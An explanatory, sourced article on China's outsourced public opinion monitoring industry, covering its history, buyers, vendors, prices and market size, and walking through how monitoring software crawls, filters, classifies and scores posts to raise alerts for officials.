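# How states use public opinion monitoring services, and what this shows about AI surveillance

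## What are public opinion monitoring services, and how do we know about them?

Public opinion monitoring means collecting and analysing online speech for an institution that wants to know, and often to influence, what people say about it. Governments in many countries pay for such services. The trade is largest and best documented in China, where Communist Party committees and government agencies buy software, analysts and written reports from private firms and from the commercial arms of state media. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong 2026) puts the Chinese business at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

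A report from February 2020 gives an idea of what customers receive. Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old eye doctor in Wuhan, had tried to warn others about the new coronavirus, and police had punished him for "spreading rumors". News of his death broke on 7 February. *Message Control*, an investigation of the industry by the online magazine ChinaFile, describes how staff at a company called Warming High-Tech were drafting a special report for "relevant central authorities" within hours. The company had already been tracking mentions of Li's name for several days. Its analysts told officials that discussion of Li had flooded the internet and that the public's grief and anger called for an urgent response. They recommended sending more help to the affected regions and letting business elsewhere resume gradually. They also advised officials to affirm Li's contribution, and to find and shut down rumours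 and ill-intentioned messages from "foreign forces".

*Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that censors at first suppressed mentions of Li, but that Party and state outlets took up his story after the public outcry. This fits Warming's advice but does not show that the advice had any effect, since officials could see the outcry for themselves.

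### Yuqing and the public opinion incident

The Chinese word for what Warming tracked is *yuqing*, which English writers translate imprecisely as "public opinion" or "public sentiment". Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, told ChinaFile that it means roughly what people under the Party's rule express about matters relevant to that rule. Hu and Chen (2017), in *Yuqing*, contrast it with the older word *yulun*, which came into Chinese as a translation of the Western idea of public opinion. In their view, *yulun* moved away from that meaning and became an instrument of government, and *yuqing* is its descendant for the internet age, with control as part of its meaning. Hu, a media scholar at Peking University, has also called *yuqing* a kind of intelligence on public opinion, in a talk that CSAA's *From Yulun to Yuqing* (2016) summarises. According to Hu, monitoring began as a way for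 leaders to learn about grievances and solve them, and gradually became a way to contain opinions.

Officials describe this monitoring more favorably. The deputy Party chief of Kashgar, in Xinjiang, told the state newspaper China Daily in 2013 that his government had read online comments about its new rules for electric bikes, learned that people wanted time to adjust, and delayed fines for three months. We have no reason to think he invented this, but the same office can also use the same reports to suppress complaints.

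A *public opinion incident* is the official term for an online controversy that spreads beyond the authorities' control. *How China Monitors Public Opinion on the Internet* (Shih and Xue 2018) describes such incidents as uproars in large online communities over hot-button issues. In a 2016 directive, the State Council, China's cabinet, complained about how often these incidents happened and told agencies at every level to set up monitoring and response systems.

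### Monitoring, censorship and commenting

People often confuse monitoring with censorship and organised commenting. A monitoring service finds posts, sorts them and tells the client about them. Censorship removes or blocks posts. In China the platforms do most of this themselves, because the law makes them liable for what their users publish. Green and colleagues describe how propaganda departments and local cyberspace offices, which are branches of the national internet regulator, also send the platforms takedown requests. In organised commenting, the authorities pay or assign online commenters, who do not disclose this, to post in their support. People call these commenters the "50-Cent Party", after a rumoured fee per post, although Ohlberg (2026) notes in *Outsourcing Influence* that many are government employees or volunteers.

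The distinction matters because an agency that can see a post often cannot remove it. Hou (2018), a sociologist who interviewed frontline officials and visited monitoring agencies, found that local governments can censor only the websites they manage. They cannot directly delete posts on the big commercial sites of Sina, Baidu or Tencent. Some used to pay technology firms with contacts among the sites' editors to get posts deleted, until the central government outlawed paid deletion in 2015.

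Monitoring is easily confused with censorship, as a much-repeated estimate shows. In 2013 the Beijing News estimated that two million people in China monitored online opinion. According to Boehler's *Two million 'internet opinion analysts' employed to monitor China's vast online population*, these people work for both government and business, read social media, and brief local leaders each day by text message and written report. ChinaFile cites the same estimate as two million government employees, excluding the platforms' in-house censors. The two versions disagree about whom the figure covers, but neither describes two million people deleting posts. Index on Censorship, by contrast, reported that newly trained monitors would delete harmful messages. Some may well do so if their office has the power to.

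Much of this trade resembles ordinary brand monitoring. Meltwater, Cision and Brandwatch sell international companies software that tracks mentions of a brand, and some Chinese vendors sell the same product to companies and officials. Officials have more power to act on what they find. A company that finds an angry post can apologise or ask the platform to take it down, while a Chinese propaganda department can order the post's removal and the police can detain its author.

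### From internal bulletins to certified analysts

China's leaders had private reports on the public mood long before the internet. Journalists at the state news agency Xinhua wrote bulletins for officials on what ordinary people thought and on failings in the Party's work. Such publications are called *neibu*, "internal", and The China Story describes levels of secrecy from internal circulation to top secret, with access according to rank. Some ministries sold their lower-grade bulletins to outsiders as status symbols, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rosy Reports From Underlings Leave Chinese Leaders in the Dark*. By 2005 the Party's Central Propaganda Department also had an Office of Public Sentiment and reporting stations around the country. Their officials met that September to review their work, according to CECC's *Party Propaganda Department Convenes "Public Sentiment" Work Meeting*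 (2005).

Online forums then let citizens speak to one another at a scale that the bulletins had never had to cover. People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper, had opened forums in 1999 for protest against the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to a paper that the China Media Project translated. By the start of 2008 the country had 1.3 million bulletin boards, according to a report by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). Marbridge Daily reported the academy's advice under the headline *CASS Suggests Government Monitor Online Opinion* (2008). The central government had already begun in 2006 to stress collecting online information as a way to head off protest. Officials who read by hand could not keep pace, Hou found, and in 2009 a state policy encouraged agencies to outsource their information work to private companies.

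Vendors were active before the policy. People's Daily Online founded its monitoring unit in 2008 and later published a magazine called *Help Leaders Understand the Internet*, The World (2014) reported. Around the same time, Beijing TRS, a search and text-mining firm, was selling to censors while the security forces pursued the intellectuals behind Charter 08, a petition for democracy. Its marketing manager told the Financial Times that internet police had traditionally looked for subversive content by typing keywords into Google or Baidu, and that TRS's software would let them forecast public opinion instead of cleaning up afterwards. The Peking Duck, a blog, quotes the passage. By 2009 GoLaxy, a company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was advertising a Public Opinion Monitoring System. Ohlberg found that its promotional material used the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated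 milk powder poisoned infants, as an example of a crisis the system could help manage. The product treated the parents' anger, which warned of a real danger, as a risk to the client.

The market quickly became crowded. A Chinese military college counted 104 certified systems from 93 companies in 2014, and Green and colleagues describe the products as very similar. Media companies competed with technology firms by selling their knowledge of official policy. According to Hou, monitoring was People's Daily Online's second-largest source of income in 2012, bringing in about $29 million.

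Skilled staff were harder to find than software. On 5 September 2013 a training centre of the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, together with People's Daily Online, launched a course and examination for "public opinion analysts". *Public opinion analysts get exam recognition* (He, 2013), a China Daily article, reports that the course covered eight subjects in four and a half days, including analysis methods and crisis intervention, followed by written and online exams, for a fee of 7,800 yuan (1,270 dollars). Index on Censorship gives a lower fee, 6,800 yuan, and lists five grades from assistant analyst to senior manager. Shan Xuegang of the People's Daily Online unit explained that the course was needed because most people in the job relied on experience and self-study, and their work fell short of what users expected. A television presenter who lectured officials on media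 relations wrote that the reports officials got from their subordinates were scattered information copied from the internet.

The certificate probably didn't change much. In several of the roughly 3,100 procurement notices that ChinaFile collected, the buyer requests analysts by that title, but only two notices list official certification as a requirement.

### What the software does

Most monitoring products rely on text analytics, which is software that sorts, scores or summarises written language. The simplest tool is the keyword rule, which flags posts that contain given words or combinations of words. A traffic police department might ask for every post that contains its city's name, "traffic police" and "bribe". Such rules are easy to write and check, but also easy to dodge. Hou recounts that when Weibo, China's main microblogging site, blocked the hashtag MeTooInChina, activists switched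 to "rice bunny", which is pronounced like "me too" in Chinese.

A classifier is a model that assigns texts to categories. Engineers typically train it on many posts that people have already labelled, for example as complaints about the police or as something else, until its output matches the labels. It can then sort posts that contain none of the keywords on a list. Sentiment analysis is classification by attitude or emotion, most often as positive, negative or neutral. Vendors sell it as a gauge of political trouble, but it measures that only indirectly. A post mourning Li Wenliang and a complaint about a cold dinner are both negative, while a calm message giving the time and place of a protest may well be classified as neutral.

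A large language model (LLM) is a general model, trained on very large amounts of text, that can classify, summarise and write. Older systems needed a separate classifier for each task, but an operator can describe a task to an LLM in a sentence, and the same model can draft the report to the client. Chinese vendors now build LLMs into their products.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The trade in public opinion monitoring services is secretive, and different kinds of evidence about it help answer different questions. Experiments are generally the strongest evidence of whether a service does what its buyer wanted, and vendors' advertising is the weakest.

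Researchers can learn what leads to deletion on a Chinese platform by posting matched texts and recording which ones are removed. Outsiders cannot run similar experiments on the reports officials receive, so researchers can learn more about censorship than about monitoring from experiments.

Leaked files are the next source. Staff wrote them for one another, so they can reveal things a company wouldn't advertise. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from GoLaxy, which Vanderbilt University has archived. Ohlberg concluded from them that the company had struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. But a leak covers only one company and can mix plans with results. Researchers who examined the fake accounts in the GoLaxy files found that they were at an early stage and not yet part of a sophisticated campaign.

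Fieldwork can reveal practices that nobody writes down. Hou (2018), in *Digital Surveillance with Knowledge Production*, drew on visits to six providers in Beijing and interviews with 43 people in the industry. He learned from interviews that salesmen would put clients in touch with attackers who flood a website with traffic until it goes down, a service the firms keep out of their contracts and off their websites. But interviewees may exaggerate or not know the answer. Hou found more than 900 companies in business registration data, while a product manager told him the true number was over 2,000. Access is also getting worse. In *Navigating Through The Fog*, Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch and colleagues (2025), six scholars who study sensitive topics in China, describe difficult field access and risks to the people they interview.

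Procurement notices, which include government tenders and contract awards, are the most plentiful source. They show what an agency asked for in its own words, but not how well the service worked. When the propaganda department of Shijingshan, a district of Beijing, demanded early warnings with an accuracy of at least 80 per cent, it was setting a condition for bidders, not reporting a measured result. Officials may also copy one another's tenders, so a notice may not reflect what the agency itself wanted. ChinaFile found that a court in Tibet and a city management bureau in Beijing had asked for exactly the same specifications six months apart.

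The collections also have gaps. ChinaFile's *Methodology* explains that its 3,108 notices, dated from January 2007 to August 2020, come from one national website. Some provinces post there more diligently than others, and authorities may have removed notices they later judged sensitive, so a province with few notices may not have bought less. The notices can also overcount purchases, because one purchase can appear as an announcement, an amendment and an award. Only 1,271 of the notices record an awarded contract. Messingschlager, in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, calls this sort of problem "patterned missingness" and recommends checking one kind of source against another. *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026) does this by comparing more than 3,000 procurement documents with a dozen interviews. Agreement between ChinaFile and Ohlberg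 is weaker confirmation, because Ohlberg co-wrote the ChinaFile study.

Green and colleagues report that researchers affiliated with China's broadcasting regulator filed two patents in 2020 for "public opinion guidance tools" that extract data from video and audio. The filings show that the researchers described these methods and wanted to own them, but not whether anyone built or bought the tools.

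Company claims are the weakest evidence of performance. The Japan Times' *China tunes in to public opinion* (2013) reported that the People's Daily centre analysed every comment by China's 591 million internet users. But buyers of such systems were writing tenders that set a minimum number of websites to cover, which they would have had little reason to do if vendors could already read everything.

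But vendors' own publicity is one of the few public sources on military and intelligence customers. These units typically do not publish detailed tenders, so the public record is weighted towards propaganda offices, police, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus. Ohlberg could name the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, as a customer of TRS because TRS lists it as one. The company does not disclose what the ministry bought or how the ministry uses it.

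## Who buys the services, and why?

Military and intelligence units publish little about their purchases, but many civilian offices publish procurement notices. Two groups of researchers have used these notices to identify the customers.

For ChinaFile, Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg searched the national procurement website for notices that had any of a few keywords about public opinion, public sentiment or online commenting in the title or the purchasing office's name. About 600 of the 3,108 notices they collected had attachments, some of which explain in detail why the office wanted the service. Companies that act as agents for the buyers write these attachments and run the bidding, which may be another reason why tenders from offices far apart sometimes match word for word.

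The search misses an unknown number of purchases whose titles don't mention public opinion or commenting. In August 2026, for example, Shanghai Open University invited bids to collect posts, videos and comments from Weibo, Douyin and other platforms, with analysts on duty around the clock during sudden incidents. The tender was titled *网络信息采集分析服务* (2026), or "online information collection and analysis service".

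Ong and colleagues used interviews and a collection of similar size to study what an authoritarian government does when it lacks the technical capacity to control online speech alone. They found that the Chinese state hands some of the work to private firms and to the profit-making arms of state-owned companies. Both collections consist of Chinese government procurement documents, so they probably overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples.

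### The buyers

Among the contracts that ChinaFile could confirm were awarded, the most common buyers were propaganda departments and the online news centres and information centres that work closely with them. Police and other public security bodies came next. This is to be expected, since these offices are responsible for watching online speech. But courts, prosecutors, hospitals, tax offices, universities, land bureaus and the Export-Import Bank of China also bought some kind of monitoring system.

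Most of these buyers wanted to know what people said about them. The traffic police in Lanzhou, a city in the north-west, asked for a service to monitor the whole internet around the clock for mentions of their office. A border inspection station in Shenzhen wanted a system to search Hong Kong and Taiwanese media for criticism of the station. The committee that maintains Tiananmen Square and its surroundings sought a vendor to search Chinese-language sites abroad, including "hostile" ones, for sensitive material about the area.

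Some of these purchases would be uncontroversial in any country. An institute for traditional Chinese medicine wanted reports at any hour of safety problems with traditional remedies, which could protect patients. Other buyers were looking after their own image. In 2018 the provincial government of Gansu asked for information on what the public thought of individual leaders, to "maintain leaders' good images". The propaganda department of Fuzhou, a coastal city, listed the topics it wanted to follow in 2017, including natural disasters and traffic accidents, but also demonstrations, speech attacking the Party committee, and city rankings that might affect Fuzhou's reputation.

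### Why offices want monitoring

A few buyers set out their reasons. In June 2017 the propaganda department of Jiayuguan, a small city in Gansu, wrote that negative opinion about the city was growing by the day, and that its staff had too many websites and too much information to monitor to catch the criticism in time. It argued that the way officials responded to an incident would decide how the incident developed, so the local cyberspace office urgently needed software and a team to run it. The department assumed that criticism was a danger and did not discuss whether any of it was right.

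The State Council presented its 2016 directive as part of its open government policy, but the directive also required offices to set up systems for monitoring and responding to public opinion. Ohlberg argues that this boosted the industry, because universities, courts and hospitals were now accountable for how they responded to public opinion incidents, as propaganda departments and police were. To respond quickly, an office has to learn about complaints quickly. It usually can't suppress them, because the directive left the investigation and punishment of online speech to a much smaller group of public security and internet agencies. But an ordinary office can monitor complaints, and it can pay someone else to do so.

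Officials justify their purchases by citing the directive, speeches by Party leaders, and a 2019 article in which Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo, urged all districts to pay more attention to public opinion. But the market is older than the directive. Fong (2014) reported nearly 200 public tenders for monitoring systems two years before the directive appeared. Hou found more than 400 tenders and contract briefings in 2018. These counts and ChinaFile's come from different searches, so we can't use them to measure how fast the trade grew. Officials who already wanted a system may also have cited the directive because it was convenient support for a budget request.

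Officials' fear for their careers probably matters at least as much as the directive. Iza Ding, a political scientist quoted by ChinaFile, writes that citizens' complaints affect the job security of officials, and that public opinion can play a decisive and sometimes capricious part in what happens to them. Hou found that each level of the propaganda system is responsible for public discussion in its own area, and that superiors can penalise a department that fails to deal with a crisis.

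Officials who hear of a complaint early may save their careers by solving the problem or by trying to keep it from their superiors. According to ChinaFile, China's political system rewards officials who keep bad news from reaching Beijing, although a failed cover-up can end a career. Some vendors also sell a way to report bad news upward. Xinhua Data, which belongs to the state news agency, offers local officials an internal channel for reporting major public opinion incidents directly to the central authorities. Officials may prefer to report an incident themselves if they know it will come out anyway.

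Some government offices buy these services simply to meet quotas. A sales director told Hou that demand for automated commenting came mainly from propaganda offices and the police, and that its most direct cause was the central government's numerical requirement for pro-government comments. Officials who must meet that requirement have a reason to buy the product even if they doubt that it influences readers.

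The last reason offices buy these services is that they are short of staff. In 2017 the State Taxation Administration asked for a team of ten working in three shifts around the clock. The Beijing traffic police wanted at least three analysts on duty at all hours, all year. Few offices could staff such a rota themselves, and hiring more officials is difficult. Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told ChinaFile that one of the leadership's priorities was to limit the growth of the bureaucracy.

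According to Ong and colleagues, the state outsources to make up for technical capacity it lacks. This fits the software purchases, but the tenders for shift workers suggest that many offices also lacked ordinary staff to read posts and write them up, and used vendors partly to supply those workers.

### Forty systems in one city

ChinaFile found that about 40 Party and state offices in Beijing alone have each sought their own monitoring system. They were watching much the same platforms, so a single shared service would surely have been cheaper.

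Christian Göbel, a political scientist at the University of Vienna who studies how Chinese local governments collect data, found that offices rarely share data with one another. Inertia is sometimes the reason. But officials also compete for promotion, and Göbel notes that those in propaganda departments compete with those in the police and other bureaus. A propaganda department that passed on an early warning might save a rival from embarrassment. The 2016 directive probably made this worse, since superiors could now judge each department on how well it managed opinion about itself.

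ChinaFile also gives a less cynical reason, which is that buyers want information so specific that most of it would be useless to anyone else. Traffic police, for example, have little use for rumours about a hospital. On this view, the 40 systems are wasteful mainly because each office pays separately to collect the same posts, which a vendor can gather once and sell many times.

Some places have tried to pool the work. In 2019 the propaganda department of Liucheng, a county in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted one system to meet the monitoring needs of every county department. The specification included a "competition analysis" that would rank the departments by how favourably the public saw them, so the shared system would have kept them competing and given the propaganda department their scores.

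### The sellers

Hou divides the main sellers into technology firms and media organisations. Technology firms use software to gather and sort text, and many prefer to call themselves data companies. Media organisations at first had to rely on technology firms or universities for data analysis. Now they mainly sell written reports based on their knowledge of official policy, and they can use their own outlets to answer criticism or publish favourable stories for a client.

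Ohlberg estimates that a large share of vendors belong to or grew out of official media. People's Daily, Xinhua, China Radio International and China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, are all in the business. One likely reason is "media convergence", a policy that requires official outlets to expand into new media so that the Party stays dominant there. Buyers may also prefer vendors with good connections in Beijing. ChinaFile found that government offices sometimes hire state-linked firms without inviting other bids.

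Money is another reason. In *How Public Opinion Monitoring Services Are Reshaping Chinese Media*, Wang, Huang and Yin used interviews, fieldwork and documents to study how this business affects news organisations. They describe consulting as a "third role" for Chinese media, beside reporting the news and spreading the Party's ideas. The work includes managing crises when dissenting voices appear, routinely monitoring opinion, and occasionally training information officials. They conclude that it helps media organisations through financial difficulties and significantly changes their relationship with the state. A newspaper that sells crisis advice to a city government has a reason to go easy on that government in its news pages, even without an order to do so.

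Research institutes have also moved into this business. The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has a network of commercial spin-offs, including GoLaxy, whose chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director. The academy's Institute of Automation has ties to the vendors Wenge and Eversmart. Wenge's chairman said in an interview that researchers at the institute hold shares in the firm, to encourage their "entrepreneurial enthusiasm". Researchers with such shares make money when a propaganda office buys what they invent.

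Run Technologies in Beijing is jointly owned by the company Addsino and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. A police bureau that hires Run Technologies is therefore partly paying its own ministry.

Beijing TRS, the search and text-mining firm that was selling to censors by 2008, is now a listed company and one of the best-known vendors. Jamestown Foundation's *Evaluating the Utility of Global Data Collection by Chinese Firms* records the company's claim that more than 8,000 organisations use its products, including 80 per cent of national ministries and commissions and 60 per cent of provincial government bodies. The claim covers all of its products, so we can't tell from it how many of these bodies use TRS to monitor opinion.

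Even a company with so many clients does not dominate the market. Ohlberg found no monopoly in basic monitoring, where many firms offer overlapping products. Government offices routinely hire different vendors, many of them local firms or local branches. Eefung comes from Hunan in the south and Anting from Heilongjiang in the far north-east. Procurement rules may help keep the market divided. For example, Shanghai Open University reserved its 2026 contract for small and medium-sized companies, which excludes the largest vendors.

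The work is politically delicate, and the Party is trusting companies with it, including some that have no official ties to the state. Several notices call, in identical words, for bidders with "a high degree of political sensitivity", and foreign firms rarely appear in the notices. Some vendors must sign confidentiality agreements when they win a contract, and in 2018 Gansu's provincial government classed its own monitoring system as top secret. The draft contract for the Shanghai job forbids the winner to cite the work in bids for similar projects unless the university agrees. Terms like these make the trade hard to measure from outside, because a vendor's client list may omit its most important clients.

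### What the services cost

Most contracts are small. Fong reported in 2014 that government departments typically spent tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of yuan on monitoring, and that some projects cost millions. At the exchange rate of the time, 100,000 yuan was about $16,000.

More recent prices fall in the same range. In May 2025 TRS bid 178,000 yuan, about $25,000, to monitor and evaluate website content for a data centre run by Shenzhen's human resources authorities. A smaller Shenzhen company bid 179,000 yuan, according to the Shenzhen government's result announcement, *2025年网站内容监测及评估服务项目中标（成交）结果公示* (2025). Checking website content is related to opinion monitoring but is a separate service, though some vendors sell both. TRS, a listed company that claims most of China's ministries as users, was competing with local firms for a contract worth less than many annual salaries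 in the software industry.

Shanghai Open University set a much higher maximum price of 1.989 million yuan, a little under $300,000, for work that would start after bidding closed on 24 August 2026 and finish at the end of the year. The winner may have charged less. The university wanted at least ten people working on its premises: four to collect material, four to analyse it and two to keep the archive. They had to deliver at least 120 reports and 3,500 usable items by an inspection due around 1 December.

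The 3,500 items over about 14 weeks come to fewer than 40 a day for the whole team, a surprisingly low number that one person could read in a morning. The price ceiling allows nearly 200,000 yuan per worker for about four months. The university would supply the keywords, and possibly the collection software, and the vendor's staff would sort and label the results by hand, so the contract is mostly for labour. The university describes the work as support for research, and some of it may be, but the night duty during emergencies looks more like the service a propaganda office buys.

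Some buyers outside China pay similar prices. Britain's Office for National Statistics agreed in October 2025 to pay £62,400 before tax for a media monitoring platform with eight user accounts, according to its *Provision of Daily Media Monitoring* (2025). The platform covers print, broadcast and online content, and the contract does not include a team of on-site analysts.

### How big is the market?

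Estimates of the total differ widely. Ong estimates hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Fong's article gives a figure of hundreds of billions of yuan, growing by about 50 per cent a year, and attributes it to a Chinese research institute that studies public opinion. Even the low end of Fong's range is about 30 times the high end of Ong's.

The larger figure can't be right if it refers to what vendors earn. Fong also reported that China had more than 800 monitoring companies and that the People's Daily unit, one of the strongest, could bring in up to 200 million yuan a year. If the market was worth 200 billion yuan, the average company would have earned about 250 million, more than the People's Daily unit. Even at a million yuan per contract, a high price, customers would have had to sign 200,000 contracts a year. The article was translated from Chinese, which counts in units of ten thousand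 and a hundred million, so translators can easily be off by a factor of ten. But even a tenth of the figure would be hard to reconcile with the price of most contracts.

The larger figure would make more sense as the cost of everyone who does this kind of work. If the much-quoted two million opinion analysts each earned 50,000 yuan a year, their pay would total 100 billion yuan. But according to Boehler, most of them were government employees, whose salaries are not income for vendors. There is no sign that the institute calculated its figure this way, but the example shows that a figure for the whole monitoring effort can easily exceed the market for outside services.

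Ong's estimate is much more credible, though the public record supports only part of it. If each of the 1,271 awards in ChinaFile's collection had been worth a million yuan, the total would be under $200 million over more than 13 years. But monitoring contracts need renewing, and Ohlberg describes continuous demand from thousands of administrative units. If 5,000 of them spent 300,000 yuan a year each, the market would be worth about $210 million a year, within Ong's range.

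Ong also credits vendors with a technical precision that the state lacks, and takes the size of the industry as a sign that outsourcing has succeeded. The industry's size does not show this, because an industry can also grow when a directive obliges offices to buy, or when officials want to show their superiors that they were watching. Customers with these motives would keep paying for a mediocre service.

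The gap between Ong's estimate and the awards on the national website probably comes from purchases the website does not show. ChinaFile's main collection left out the provinces' own procurement sites. On those sites, ChinaFile found that a police bureau in the small north-eastern city of Tieling wanted to post on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from thousands of accounts. Contracts with the army and the intelligence services would add to the total, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

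## How does a post become an alert?

Vendors' products are much alike and turn posts into warnings in similar steps. Software collects a post, compares it with keyword rules, sorts it by topic and attitude, and estimates how far it may spread. If the post passes a threshold, an analyst reads it and decides whether to tell the client. *网络舆情分析与管理* (Hao, 2026), a textbook for Chinese university students, groups the methods under collection, sentiment analysis, hot-topic analysis and social network analysis.

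Suppose a traveller at Beijing West railway station writes on Weibo at 8.12 one evening: "Waited two hours for a taxi at Beijing West. Touts want 300 yuan for a ten-minute ride. Where are the police?" The Beijing Key Station Area Management Committee buys monitoring for eight railway station areas, including this one, and two airports. *2026年北京市重点站区舆情监测服务项目需求公示附件* lists the committee's requirements for 2026. The post and its scores below are invented, but the requirements of the committee and the other buyers are real.

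### Collecting the post

The vendor first gets a copy of the post, usually with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves their contents. In August 2018 the high court of Tibet asked for a system that covered at least 30,000 websites, 3,000 forums and 1,000 digital newspapers, according to ChinaFile. It also wanted posts collected from Weibo and from public accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, at intervals of minutes. The police of Zherong, a county in the south-eastern province of Fujian, wanted new posts in under a minute if possible, and in three minutes at most.

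The Tibetan court also required more than 95 per cent accuracy in "page analysis". A web page mixes an article with menus, advertisements and links, and the software has to pick out the title, author, time and text. The court probably meant that the software should do this correctly for at least 95 pages in 100. That figure doesn't measure whether the software can tell a complaint from a joke. The errors also tend to cluster, because all the pages on a site share a layout. When a site changes its design, the software can fail on every page there until an engineer adjusts it. If every site had the same number of pages, a system could fail on 1,500 of the 30,000 sites and still score 95 per cent.

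The station committee's numbers are much bigger. Its vendor must process at least 150 million items a day from sources that include over 100 million Weibo accounts, over 40 million WeChat public accounts and over 200 million accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A crawler that checked 100 million Weibo accounts once a minute would have to load about 1.7 million pages a second, and Weibo would surely block it. A vendor can instead search the platform for keywords, visit busy accounts more often than quiet ones, or buy the data. Some of the vendors' customers also buy data directly. ChinaFile found that the state newspaper China Daily paid annual fees to Meltwater and two other Western companies.

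Very few of the 150 million items can be about railway stations. The figure presumably covers everything the vendor collects for all its clients, and it is the same as in the committee's requirement for 2025, *舆情监测服务项目附件*.

Software has to turn the speech in a video into text before it can search it. In 2019 the cyberspace office of Yanqing, a district of Beijing, asked for a system that could recognise Chinese and English speech, and said that audio and video were still fairly hard to process. In *彩票市场舆情管理项目需求* (2025), Beijing's sports lottery centre asked for news from at least 40 television channels, with the video and a full transcript of each item.

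The next job is to remove duplicates, since popular posts get copied many times. Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies, a common method is to cut each text into short overlapping runs of characters and compare the two sets. The similarity is the number of runs the texts share, divided by the number of different runs in both together:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the traveller's post contains 40 different runs, a slightly edited copy contains 44, and they share 36. Together they contain 40 + 44 − 36 = 48 different runs, so the similarity is 36/48, or 0.75. A system that treats anything above 0.7 as the same text will show the analyst one post instead of two. It should still count the copies, because the number of people repeating a complaint is a large part of what the client wants to know.

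### Matching keyword rules

The station committee wants software that can combine keywords with AND, OR and NOT, and a list of more than 3,000 keywords. A rule for taxi trouble at one station might look like this, in translation:

("Beijing West" OR "West Station") AND (taxi OR tout OR queue) AND NOT (hotel OR vacancy)

The traveller's post contains "Beijing West" and "taxi" and neither of the excluded words, so it passes. The exclusions are meant to remove advertisements for hotels and jobs near the station, but they also remove a complaint that touts had dragged a family to an overpriced hotel, which the committee would want to see. If the vendor drops the exclusions, the advertisements come back. A post that names only the street outside the station fails the first part of the rule, even if its writer isn't trying to evade it with a pun or a code word.

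Buyers usually want their own keyword lists. The lottery centre asked for a dedicated keyword library covering the main people connected with it, its main lines of business and information that could seriously affect it. Shenzhen's veterans affairs bureau (2026) requires the vendor to hand over a document recording the keywords, topics and alert rules it has set. The document is useful because officials can read a keyword rule and see why a post did or didn't match it, which they can't do with most classifiers.

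### From a probability to a yes or no

A classifier typically produces a number between 0 and 1, which engineers treat as the probability that a post belongs to a category. One simple kind, logistic regression, gives each feature of the text a weight, adds the weights up to a total z, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the category is "complaint about order at the station" and the starting value is −2.0. In training, the model learned weights of 1.4 for a long wait, 1.2 for touts and 1.0 for a question about where the police are. The traveller's post scores z = −2.0 + 1.4 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 1.6, which gives a p of about 0.83. A neural network reaches z by a much longer calculation, but usually converts it to p in the same or a similar way.

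The software still needs a threshold to turn 0.83 into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5 the post counts as a complaint, and with 0.9 it does not. The model can't settle where the threshold should be, because that depends on which mistake is worse. If a missed complaint costs the client M and a false alarm costs F, it pays to flag a post whenever p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

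p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01. An official whose career can end over one missed incident, and who pays a vendor to read the false alarms, has good reason to want a very low threshold. The threshold calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that about 83 of every 100 posts scored 0.83 are complaints. The probabilities are often inaccurate on new topics that were rare in the training data.

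A system may run several classifiers on the same post, one for topic, one for sentiment and perhaps one for political sensitivity. The Shenzhen bureau wants posts graded by importance and urgency according to preset standards, which the vendor has to write down. The bureau also expects the vendor to judge whether a post is true, which is rarely possible from the text alone. For example, someone would have to ask the traveller or go and look to find out whether touts at Beijing West were charging 300 yuan.

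### Scoring spread and influence

So far the system has identified the post as an angry complaint and matched it to the right station. Thousands of such complaints get little attention, so the system also estimates how widely this one is likely to spread. The simplest measures are the number of reposts, how fast that number is growing, and how many followers the author and the reposters have. Suppose the traveller has 300 followers and gets four reposts in the first ten minutes. At 8.31 a local news blogger with 600,000 followers shares the post, and it gets 220 reposts in the next ten minutes. The text and its sentiment score haven't changed, but a system that weighs reach and growth would now rank the post far higher.

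Blake Miller, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, told ChinaFile that limited resources make this kind of ranking necessary. In his example, officials can focus on the 500 people whose posts are widely shared instead of 50,000 retweets. Huaqiao University's journalism school, which wanted to monitor media for overseas Chinese, asked for software that could trace the chain through which news spreads and find the tipping points and opinion leaders.

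Other buyers choose the accounts in advance. The Tianjin Center for Disease Control and Prevention wanted to watch "5,000 sensitive Weibo accounts", and the Beijing Federation of Trade Unions wanted to follow particular users around the clock.

In a leaked description of one of its systems, the vendor GoLaxy claimed to collect from 8 million sources. It said that for two political events, the system had narrowed 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong down to more than 3,000 main participants, more than 100 opinion leaders and more than 20 news outlets. The company was trying to impress officials, and the passage doesn't show how many of the 3,000 were correctly identified.

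Some buyers also want forecasts. In 2019 the Beijing High People's Court asked for a module that would compare new sensitive information with more than three years of past data and predict the risks. Forecasts based on this kind of data probably work better for small, frequent events than for large ones, since three years may include only a handful of major court scandals.

### Setting off an alert

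In 2018 a buyer that identified itself only as "a certain work unit" listed five kinds of early warning:

- a large number of reposts or shares;
- a sensitive keyword from a preset list;
- a post by a "key opinion leader";
- a post on a website where public opinion incidents often break out;
- an anniversary, when the system steps up its monitoring automatically.

The anniversaries included those connected with the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and with Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The anniversary warning takes effect even if nobody has posted anything. The opinion-leader and website warnings depend on who is posting or where, and only the keyword warning depends on what a post says. A monitoring system can therefore be quite useful to its owner with very little ability to interpret language.

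In the invented case, the traveller's post would set off a keyword alert within a few minutes. The blogger's repost at 8.31 would set off an opinion-leader alert, and the repost alert would follow shortly after.

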